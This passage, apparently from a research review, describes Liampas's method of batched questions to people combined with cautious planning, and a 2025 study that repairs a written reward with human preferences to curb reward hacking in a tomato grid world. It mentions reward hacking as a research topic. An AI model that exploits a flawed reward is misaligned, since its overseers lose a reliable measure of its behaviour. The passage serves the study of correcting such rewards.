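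Liampas combines such questions with a cautious planner. The robot groups the environments it meets into batches and, for each batch, selects the questions it expects to be most informative. A person answers each question separately for every environment, and the resulting posterior is the prior for the next batch. Meanwhile, the robot plans with either the lowest sampled reward in each state or the average minus a multiple of the variance, so it becomes cautious again when a new feature appears.

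Questions matter most when the robot underrates a good option, because its behaviour gives people little chance to notice the mistake. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method that uses human preferences to correct a written reward. In a grid world with tomatoes, the method needed more preferences when the reward wrongly penalised some tomato states than when it was too generous. This is probably because a robot visits the states it overrates, where people can see the error, and avoids those it underrates.
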